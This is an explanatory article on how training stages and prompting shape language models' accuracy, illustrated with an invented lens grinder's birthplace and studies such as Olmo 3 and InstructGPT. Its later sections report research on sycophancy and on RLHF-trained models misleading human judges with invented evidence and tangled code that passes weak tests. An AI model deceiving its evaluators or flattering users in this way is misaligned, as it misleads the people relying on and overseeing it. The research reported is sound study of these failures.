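# How far human feedback and prompting can make language models accurate and useful

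## What is done to a language model before it answers anyone?

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. These pieces, called tokens, are usually short words or parts of longer ones. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models.

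Predicting text is a different job from answering questions well, so developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Mid-training continues this on a smaller and better selection. All later training that changes the weights is called post-training, and this is the stage that uses human feedback. The prompt comes last. It is the text the model receives in use, and it can include instructions and documents but doesn't change the weights. Researchers disagree about how accurate and useful the later steps can make a model, and much of the disagreement is about what each step does.

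The companies behind the leading models of 2026 publish little about their training. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes nearly everything about how it trains its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one family of them, including the training data, the code and the intermediate versions. These models are a good guide to the order of the training stages, but the largest has 32 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards, so their performance is a poor guide to that of the best assistants.

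The question "Where was Halvard Quennell born?" will serve as an example at each stage. Quennell and all the answers below are invented. Suppose he ground lenses for lighthouses and was born in Whitby, and that two web pages mention his birthplace.

### Pretraining and mid-training

In pretraining, the model receives a passage and predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An optimisation procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average penalty. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text. The penalty does not depend on whether a sentence is true, except to the extent that true sentences are more common or more predictable than false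 ones.

The human work is in choosing the text. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents, filtered out spam, repetitive pages and anything not in English, removed duplicates, and kept 9.7 billion. A classifier graded these for quality, and the developers dropped the worst and repeated the best up to seven times. The final mix has 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76 per cent come from web pages, 14 per cent from academic PDFs and 7 per cent from computer code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04 per cent. Quennell's two pages would have to pass all these steps, and if one copies the other, the filters would keep only one.

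The result is a base model, which continues text. It might follow "Where was Halvard Quennell born?" with "When did he die? What was his trade?", because web pages that contain one such question often contain several. It might also continue with a sentence that places his birth in Hull, a larger port on the same coast, which appears far more often in the training text.

Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the data. Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens, about a third of them from high-quality web pages and PDFs. The rest consisted of mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs, instructions with responses, and worked reasoning, most of it generated by other models. In the 32-billion-weight version, the average score on mathematics tests rose from 48.4 to 69.7, and the score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice examination questions, rose from 71.7 to 76.9. The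 mix is a compromise, because another that the developers tried, with more mathematics and code and no question-and-answer data, gave better results on mathematics and code but clearly worse results on general questions. The practice predates Olmo 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the institute's previous generation of models, attributes gains on many tests to specialised data used late in pretraining.

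Training on a final 100 billion tokens, rich in long documents, raised the amount of text the model can handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. This maximum limits how much a user can put into a prompt. Ettinger and colleagues call only the model produced by all three steps "base". By then it has been trained on billions of tokens of questions with answers, so the textbook description of a base model that merely rambles on is out of date. It would quite likely answer the question about Quennell, though not in a dependable form.

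### Example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with answers. The model learns to predict each answer from its prompt, token by token as before, and its weights change again. In the original recipe, contractors wrote the answers by hand. Other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated the answers for Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out its reasoning before it replies. Its SFT set has about 2.25 million examples. Programs discarded code that failed its tests and responses that broke the instructions in the prompt. People still supplied many of the prompts, including about 76,000 from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

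SFT also introduces the special markers that show where a user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. When Ettinger and colleagues introduced them during mid-training instead, the score on a test of school arithmetic fell from 49 to 0. Test scores always depend on the format of a model's output as well as its ability. Here the model had mostly kept its ability to do arithmetic, but it was printing the markers in its output, and the scoring program could no longer find the answers.

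The SFT model answers the running question with "Halvard Quennell was born in Hull." The sentence is short, grammatical and confident, like the examples. It is also a hallucination, the term for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

### Preferences and automatic checks

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two or more answers to one prompt and picks the best. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to score any answer. The language model then writes answers to new prompts, and training raises the probability of those that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. This process optimises predicted approval. Raters tend to like full and friendly answers, so the reply about Quennell might now be a paragraph on Hull, its shipping trade and the demand for lighthouse lenses, with an offer to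 say more. The birthplace is still wrong, but a rater who has never heard of Quennell cannot tell. If the user adds that he always thought it was Leeds, the model may change its answer to Leeds, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy.

Olmo 3's preference stage has no human raters. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly from pairs of answers, without a reward model. For the Think variant, Ettinger and colleagues took up to 200,000 prompts and had a 32-billion-weight model from the Qwen 3 family write the preferred answers and a model about one-fiftieth of the size write the rejected ones. They assumed that the larger model would usually do better. A 7-billion-weight development version had an average test score of 70.3. Training it further to imitate the preferred answers lowered the score to 64.5, while training it instead on the contrast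 between preferred and rejected answers raised the score to 72.9. So a model can learn something from a comparison that it does not learn from the better answer alone. These results are not evidence about human raters, but staff did take part at this stage by questioning the candidate versions by hand and considering their impressions alongside the test scores.

The last stage of training, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that pass an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's result with the known solution and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs software tests. For an instruction such as a word limit, it counts the words. The model attempts each problem several times, and the update depends on the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average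 is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and the update adjusts the weights to favour whatever the successes had in common. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers leave such groups out.

The roughly 105,000 prompts for this stage divide into about 30,000 each for mathematics and precise instructions, 23,000 for code and 21,000 for general chat. A simple program can't check the answers to chat prompts, so another language model scores them between 0 and 1. The stage therefore relies partly on judgment, although it is named for verification. The order of the stages seems to matter. In the 7-billion-weight version, the average was 74.1 when training on checked answers followed preference training and 71.9 when it followed SFT directly, though each figure comes from a single run.

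There is no answer key for Quennell's birthplace. Just after this stage, a model may write several paragraphs of reasoning, perhaps about where the surname is common and where lens grinders found work, and then conclude that he was born in Hull.

### The prompt

Once developers release a model, its weights stay fixed until they train a new version, but the prompt varies from one conversation to the next. The prompt includes the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a developer or operator places before the user's first message. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems built around language models, similarly describes training as putting abilities into the weights and prompts as steering their use.

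Training and prompting depend on each other. Olmo 3 Instruct, the variant that replies without written-out reasoning, receives descriptions of its tools, such as a search function, in the system prompt. It can act on these descriptions because its supervised fine-tuning data contained about 228,000 examples of tool use. Researchers call it elicitation when a prompt or a little training makes a model reliably show an ability that it already had but rarely used.

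If the system prompt includes an instruction to admit uncertainty, the model may reply "I am not sure where Halvard Quennell was born". This is an improvement, as long as the model does not start giving the same answer about Isaac Newton. Alternatively, a search program might find one of the two web pages and place it in the prompt, a technique called retrieval. The model then answers "Whitby", but in a new conversation without the page, it answers "Hull" again.

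The phrase "prompt-level training" is confusing because people use it for two activities. One is writing instructions by hand, through trial and error, which involves no training in the technical sense. The other is learning a prompt by optimisation, in which an algorithm searches for the wording, or for a string of numbers to put in front of the input, that scores best on a set of examples. Learning a prompt involves training data and an objective, and like any training, it can fit its examples too closely. Neither activity changes the model's weights.

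### What "accurate and useful" covers

Correctness is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. Abstention is declining to answer or saying "I don't know", which is useful only when the model would otherwise have been wrong. Instruction following is doing what the prompt asks, in both content and form. Consistency is giving the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. Training can improve one of these properties while making another worse, although people don't distinguish between them in ordinary speech.

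A model answers a hundred questions about people as obscure as Quennell, claims 90 per cent confidence each time, and gets 40 right (the numbers are again invented). Its developers then train it to decline when in doubt. It now answers 50, claims 70 per cent confidence each time, and gets 35 right. False answers have dropped from 60 to 15, and the model's stated confidence, which was 50 points too high, now matches its accuracy on the questions it answers. Anyone who counts only right answers will still report that the model got worse, because those dropped from 40 to 35.

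A model can also be well calibrated without helping its user tell which answers to trust. If it claimed 40 per cent confidence in every answer and was right 40 per cent of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated. Consistency is an even weaker sign of truth, since a model that says Hull ten times out of ten is more consistent than one that says Whitby six times and Hull four, even if the correct answer is Whitby. And if the prompt demands a single place name and nothing else, a model can follow it by guessing "Hull" but not by saying "I don't know".

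The scores of the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 Think diverge in the same way. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, using ones that a program can check. PopQA consists of short factual questions, many about little-known people and things. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges the quality of chat answers. Version 3.1 is the same model as 3.0, trained for about three times as many steps of reinforcement learning.

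| Test | After SFT | After preference training | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

From preference training to version 3.1, instruction following rose 13 points (or 11 or 12, using the starting figure of 82.3 that Ettinger and colleagues give elsewhere), and factual recall fell 6. Chance probably doesn't explain the drop in recall, because repeated runs of PopQA typically differ by only about 0.2 points. But the drop may not mean that the model lost facts. The scoring looks for the reference answer within the response, so a shorter or more cautious reply can score lower even if the weights hold as many facts as before. The table leaves out two of the five qualities, calibration and abstention. On PopQA, an honest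 "I don't know" about Quennell would score zero, the same as "Hull".

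## How do human ratings change a model, and what do they improve?

People can often judge an answer they could not have written, and choosing between two answers takes less time than writing one. Ratings also carry information that example answers lack. A model that imitates text will repeat a common error roughly as often as the text does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers about the subject. Raters can teach the model not to assert it by choosing the correct answer over the wrong one, provided they know which is correct.

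### From choices to scores

The SFT model first writes two answers to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt is "Where was Halvard Quennell born?" Answer A is a friendly paragraph about Hull and its demand for lighthouse lenses, and answer B says only "He was born in Whitby." A hundred raters compare the two, and 73 choose A.

The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that each answer has a score, called its reward. If A has reward *a* and B has reward *b*, the probability that a rater chooses A is

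P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. By the same formula, the gap between the rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds, which here is log(73/27), or about 1. With a gap of 2, 88 raters in 100 would prefer the answer with the higher reward, and with a gap of 3, 95 would. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it.

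The formula assumes that all raters judge on the same scale, with some random error. A 73 to 27 split therefore gives a gap of 1 whether 73 people liked the paragraph and 27 local historians knew it was wrong, or none of the 100 knew and they leaned slightly towards the friendlier text.

People can't rate every possible answer, so developers train a reward model to predict raters' choices. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with the last layer, which produces token probabilities, replaced by one that produces a single score. The training penalty for each recorded choice is −log *p*, as in pretraining, but *p* is now the probability the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other, the penalty is about 0.3, and if it scores one point lower, about 1.3. After training on many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that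 no rater has seen.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs to compare. When the developers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because each answer appeared in several pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. They used a reward model with 6 billion weights even when training a model with 175 billion, because training was sometimes unstable with larger reward models.

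### From scores to new probabilities

The next step changes the language model itself. Its training objective has two parts, and the best model is the one that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For each answer the new model writes, one divides the answer's new probability by its old one and takes the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the new model often writes things that the starting model, normally the SFT model, would hardly ever have written. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on the kind of answers the SFT model writes, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. The penalty also stops the model from giving one high-scoring answer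 to every prompt.

The number β sets the strength of the optimisation. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training pushes the model further towards high reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β this way. Many other works, including those of Ouyang and Rafailov and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), use β for the strength of the penalty, so a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. Anyone comparing two papers has to check which meaning applies.

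If the model could take on any probabilities at all, the objective would have an exact solution:

new probability = old probability × e^(βr), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

Suppose the SFT model wrote A 20 per cent of the time and B the other 80 per cent. Suppose also that A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and β is 1. Multiplying A's 0.2 by 2.72 gives 0.54, while B's 0.8 stays the same. Dividing each by their sum, 1.34, gives A about 40 per cent and B about 60 per cent.

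Under the objective, 40 per cent is the best compromise. If the model had stayed at 20 per cent, the average reward would have been 0.20 with no penalty. At 40 per cent the average reward is 0.40 and the penalty is 0.11, which leaves about 0.3. A model that always wrote A would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.61, which leaves −0.61. Stronger optimisation raises A's share to 65 per cent at β = 2 and 97 per cent at β = 5.

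The truth of an answer plays no part in this calculation. The model now places Quennell in Hull twice as often because raters liked the paragraph. By the same arithmetic, if those 73 raters had known the answer and chosen B, B would have gone from 80 per cent to about 92. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training on a reward makes any property of answers more common exactly when that property tends to go with a high value of e^(βr) among the starting model's own answers. The property can be correctness, length, politeness or agreement with the user.

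Training multiplies each answer's old probability, so that probability limits what the training can do. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as redistributing probability among answers the pretrained model already produces. With a reward advantage of 1 and β = 1, an answer that starts at one in a million reaches only about 2.7 in a million. To become as likely as all other answers combined, it would need an advantage of nearly 14, which corresponds to a million raters preferring it for every one who doesn't. The shift is also small when the starting model already gives one kind of answer almost every time, and largest when it splits its probability about evenly between two kinds.

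Applying the formula directly is impractical because the rescaling needs a sum over every answer the model could write. Reinforcement learning approximates the result from sampled answers. It subtracts a penalty from each answer's score, based on how much more likely the answer has become since reinforcement learning began. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was the standard algorithm for several years.

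A reward model can also improve answers without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and a program keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If the SFT model in the example writes four answers, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one is A, and the program will pick it. The method gives strong results but multiplies the computation needed for every reply. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues drew 128 answers per prompt before the benefit levelled off.

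Both methods depend on a score that only approximates what people want. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, raising the learned score typically improves performance on the real objective early in training and then makes it worse. So β has to be chosen by trial, and the model with the highest reward is not necessarily the best.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF in this form involves training two models and generating text throughout the process, and it is often unstable. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective with a single round of training that resembles SFT. The idea is to run the solution backwards. If the new probability equals the old one times e^(βr), rescaled, then the reward can be read off from how much the probability has changed:

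r = (1/β) × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant comes from the rescaling, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula only uses the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. The rest can be calculated from the language model alone.

In the example, A's probability rose from 20 to about 40 per cent, and the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old is 0.70. B's fell from 80 to about 60 per cent, which gives −0.30. The difference is 1, the same gap as before, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts it back into 73 raters in 100 preferring A. DPO adjusts the weights until the model's probabilities imply the choices that the raters made. Pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round have the largest effect on the update. In the original experiments, a simpler version without this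 weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate.

DPO and RLHF share an objective but can behave differently. DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas RLHF keeps scoring new answers as the model changes. Because DPO's penalty depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, training can lower it by making the rejected answer less likely without making the preferred answer more likely.

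Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to about 6 billion weights. In one experiment the models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged each summary against one written by a person. DPO's summaries won about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's about 57 per cent. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summary 58 per cent of the time. These modest margins, on a narrow task with small models, support the claim that DPO can match PPO with far less computation, but they don't show which works better at the scale of a commercial assistant.

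### Models as raters, and written rubrics

A language model can compare two answers instead of people, following written instructions about what to look for. Its choices can then train a reward model or be used in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work on harmlessness in which people supplied only a written rubric and a model rated the answers.

In the summary experiment, GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as often as they agreed with each other. When comparing summaries from DPO and PPO, which were closely matched, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 67 to 70 per cent of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 65 per cent of the time. For two settings of PPO that were less closely matched, all these figures were between 85 and 87 per cent. But GPT-4's choices depended on its instructions. When asked only which summary was better, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries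 than people did, and it chose the DPO summary only 47 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for concision raised this to 54 per cent, closer to the human figure of 58 per cent, and changed which method appeared to win.

A rubric can also divide a judgement into smaller ones. Clay and colleagues used one for a competition problem about counting the pairs of integers that satisfy an equation. A judge model gave partial credit for each of five valid steps towards the known answer, so a model could learn from attempts that never reached it. This works because someone had already solved the problem and could list the steps. A rubric for the Quennell question might reward naming a single place, citing a source and admitting doubt where there is none to cite. But a judge that couldn't look up references could still give full marks to a confident, well-presented answer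 of "Hull" with an invented source.

The fullest recent account from a developer is Olmo 3, which describes a preference stage with no human raters. For the Instruct variant, Ettinger and colleagues added preference pairs from multi-turn conversations and adjusted answer lengths to encourage brief replies. They report that later reinforcement learning kept the replies brief while improving other abilities. A developer who uses models as raters has to correct deliberately for biases such as a preference for longer answers, much as one who employs people has to train them. The makers of the leading assistants of 2026 have mostly not published how they divide the work between people and models.

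### InstructGPT

OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, from the base model GPT-3. The study is old but remains one of the clearest tests of what human ratings can do. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers for another of about 33,000. The researchers used a further 31,000 prompts, without human labels, for reinforcement learning. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and more than 96 per cent of the data was in English.

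Pairs of raters agreed on which answer was better 72.6 per cent of the time, and pairs from a separate group, whose ratings the developers did not use for training, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. These rates measure agreement between two raters, whereas the 73 out of 100 in the example above is the share of raters who chose A. If every rater had a 73 per cent chance of choosing A, two of them would agree only about 61 per cent of the time. Because of the cost, only one rater judged most comparisons, so the data seldom showed where raters would have disagreed. The reward model predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater would have, with an accuracy of 72.4 per cent for the raters it had learned from and 69.6 per cent for those it had not.

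Raters preferred the answers of the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-weight version to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Part of the advantage came from GPT-3 not being told what was wanted. When the developers gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples, the best that two of them could find in an hour each, the large InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71 per cent. SFT on the contractors' answers improved on this prompt, and reinforcement learning on their rankings improved the results further.

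These numbers could be biased, since many of the people who judged the finished models had also supplied the ratings that trained them. But the separate group of raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The prompts could also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for models that follow instructions, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

The choice of prompts also mattered because standard language tasks differ from what customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of such tasks, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent of the time. Classification and question answering dominate these collections because they are easy to score, but they made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests. Writing and brainstorming made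 up about 57 per cent. These tasks have no answer key, so human judgement is the most direct measure of quality available.

Accuracy improved too, though less evenly. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers contained invented information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's. A rater can check for this kind of error by reading the text, but when a model has to recall a fact such as Quennell's birthplace, the prompt contains nothing to check the answer against.

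The closest test of that ability was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues state that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In their results, they describe the gains as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to do so where GPT-3 would state a falsehood, so some of the improvement in truthfulness came from declining to answer.

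The instructions given to raters help explain the mixed results. Raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, but the developers asked them to put truthfulness and avoiding harm first in the final evaluation. Raters were also told to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the developers suspect that this taught the model to hedge on easy questions. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately. It also accepted absurd premises, offering several theories when asked why one should eat socks after meditating. Bias in its answers did not improve, and its scores on some standard tests fell.

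### What preference training adds to recent open models

InstructGPT's raters compared whole models. Some open releases include a copy of the model after each training stage, so researchers can see more closely what the preference stage contributes. In Olmo 3 Think, preference training improved chat quality more than mathematics or factual recall, as one would expect from training on comparisons between answers. Instruction following got slightly worse, which can happen because an answer can be better overall without following the request exactly.

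On some tasks, most of the improvement comes from SFT, before DPO begins. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests how well a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model recalls information given earlier in the prompt. The base model failed 194 times in 400. It failed 58 times after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after training on checked answers, so SFT accounts for 136 of the 146 failures eliminated. However, DPO always came after SFT, when fewer failures remained to correct, so the comparison can't show what DPO would have achieved by itself.

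*Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares the two methods more directly, on logical reasoning that a program can check. Its 4-billion-weight models after SFT and after DPO both solve 7,213 of the same problems at least once. The DPO model alone solves another 25, and the SFT model alone solves 8. The two can therefore solve practically the same problems, but DPO improves reliability. For a model with 27 billion weights, it raised the share of problems solved on all four attempts by 1.2 points and the share of answers whose reasoning passed the check by 4.6 points. As the multiplication of probabilities would lead one to expect, a correct solution that the model already produces sometimes becomes more frequent, while one that it practically never produces still almost never appears.

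Scores on general tests tend to change little. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a variant of DPO for teaching models updated facts. Adding this preference stage changed the average over six general tests by +0.2 points in a Qwen 3 model and −2.1 in a Gemma 4 model. Ordinary DPO changed both averages by no more than a point.

Results on factual recall are less consistent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tracks accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine, while models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families train on other questions from the same set. With DPO, accuracy stays flat in all three families. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) counts the claims supported by reference sources in longer answers from the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct. The model made more supported claims after DPO than after SFT, and declined to answer more often. Training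 on checked answers then raised the share of its claims that were supported. The two findings are compatible, since a model can write out more of the facts it already recalls without recalling any new ones.

The second of these studies also tested SFT alone on the same Olmo 3 base model, using example answers rewritten to fit what the model already knew. The resulting model had a higher share of supported claims than any of the official versions, and about as many supported claims in total. At least for this kind of accuracy, using better examples did as much as adding a preference stage, which limits how much credit that stage deserves.

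## What happens when raters prefer a wrong answer?

Preference training moves a model towards the answers that raters choose, so it improves accuracy only where raters can tell which answers are accurate. In the invented case of Halvard Quennell, 73% of raters chose the friendly paragraph that wrongly said he was born in Hull, and training made the model produce that paragraph twice as often.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly optimises only the score. The score can drift away from raters' judgments, and those judgments can be wrong. More ratings help with the first problem but do little for the second.

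### What raters notice

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers look for ten kinds of error in 900 texts, which included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the prompt lowered it much less. The first group also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), probably because anyone can see a refusal but checking a fact takes work.

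Some of the texts were attention checks that paired a prompt with the answer to a different one. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither property depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression of a text and let it influence their judgement of each kind of error.

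In another experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write either cautiously or assertively. They checked a sample of 300 answers for each kind of error and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the writing was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. These figures exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5 to 24 per cent.

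Ratings like these penalise answers that admit doubt. A crowdworker would probably rate "possibly Whitby, but I am not sure" as less accurate than a firm "Hull". Assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68 in the ratings, which could mean either that assertive wording impresses people or that good answers sound assertive. Some evidence also suggests that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters considered equally good, but the comparison is weak because the models differed in many other ways. One of those other models, Cohere's Command 52B, earned good ratings with less assertive wording, so high quality does not require an overconfident tone.

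Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters who are paid for accuracy, and combining the judgements of several people, but they tested neither. Their own checks found errors that the crowd had missed, which is some evidence for the idea, although they had also designed the experiment. Expertise is also narrow, so a doctor rating answers about lighthouse lens grinders would have to look up the facts like anyone else.

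### Users as raters

Developers of public assistants can also learn from the reactions of users, who have less reason than a paid rater to check an answer. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. McVerry (2026) reports for Penn State University, in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, that people found the more conversational version more credible.

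The assistant also showed some participants a warning icon, a button they could click to verify the information, or a verification button they had to click before continuing. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. People who choose to verify may be more sceptical to begin with, so the results for the optional button probably overstate its effect.

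Warnings worked better in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 419 people. A warning about hallucinations made people judge hallucinated text as less accurate without significantly affecting their view of genuine text. The effect of tone also varies between studies. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and concluded that a polite chatbot makes them less likely to fall for its errors. This doesn't contradict the Penn State result, because politeness is different from a conversational manner, but it is evidence against a general rule that pleasant chatbots mislead people.

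More recent models can also win approval for falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The researchers told the models which side to take and allowed them to lie. On average, the models shifted belief substantially in both directions. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it, and afterwards they trusted AI more. Training a model on those ratings would favour the false side.

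The same experiments show limits to the effect. Debunking conspiracies produced more of the large changes in belief than promoting them did, and a later correction reversed the influence of the false arguments. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

### When training exploits the raters

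These studies show which errors people miss in a fixed set of answers. Wen and colleagues asked whether ordinary RLHF, with no instruction to deceive, would teach a model to write wrong answers that people miss.

The study used two tasks with known solutions. In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then had to choose one and argue for it. Teams of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests, of which there were 34 on average. The models were small, with 7 billion weights each.

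The reading model went through two separate rounds of RLHF. One used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The programming task had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests in the set. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

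Other people then judged the answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table gives the results in per cent, with the change in approval in percentage points.

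| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose while correctness hardly changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it compares approval of wrong answers to the same questions. On the reading task, judges did little better than chance before RLHF and worse than chance after RLHF with the first reward model.

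A lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them slightly more. Between 71 and 90 per cent of the judges, depending on the setup, made more errors after RLHF than before. When the researchers rewarded the models for correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the decline, rather than reinforcement learning as such.

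On the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense, and a model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and the invented statistics looked plausible. The faulty programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on running tests instead of following the code. One such program passed all the tests its judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The program written before RLHF had passed 58.3 per cent, and its faults were easier to find.

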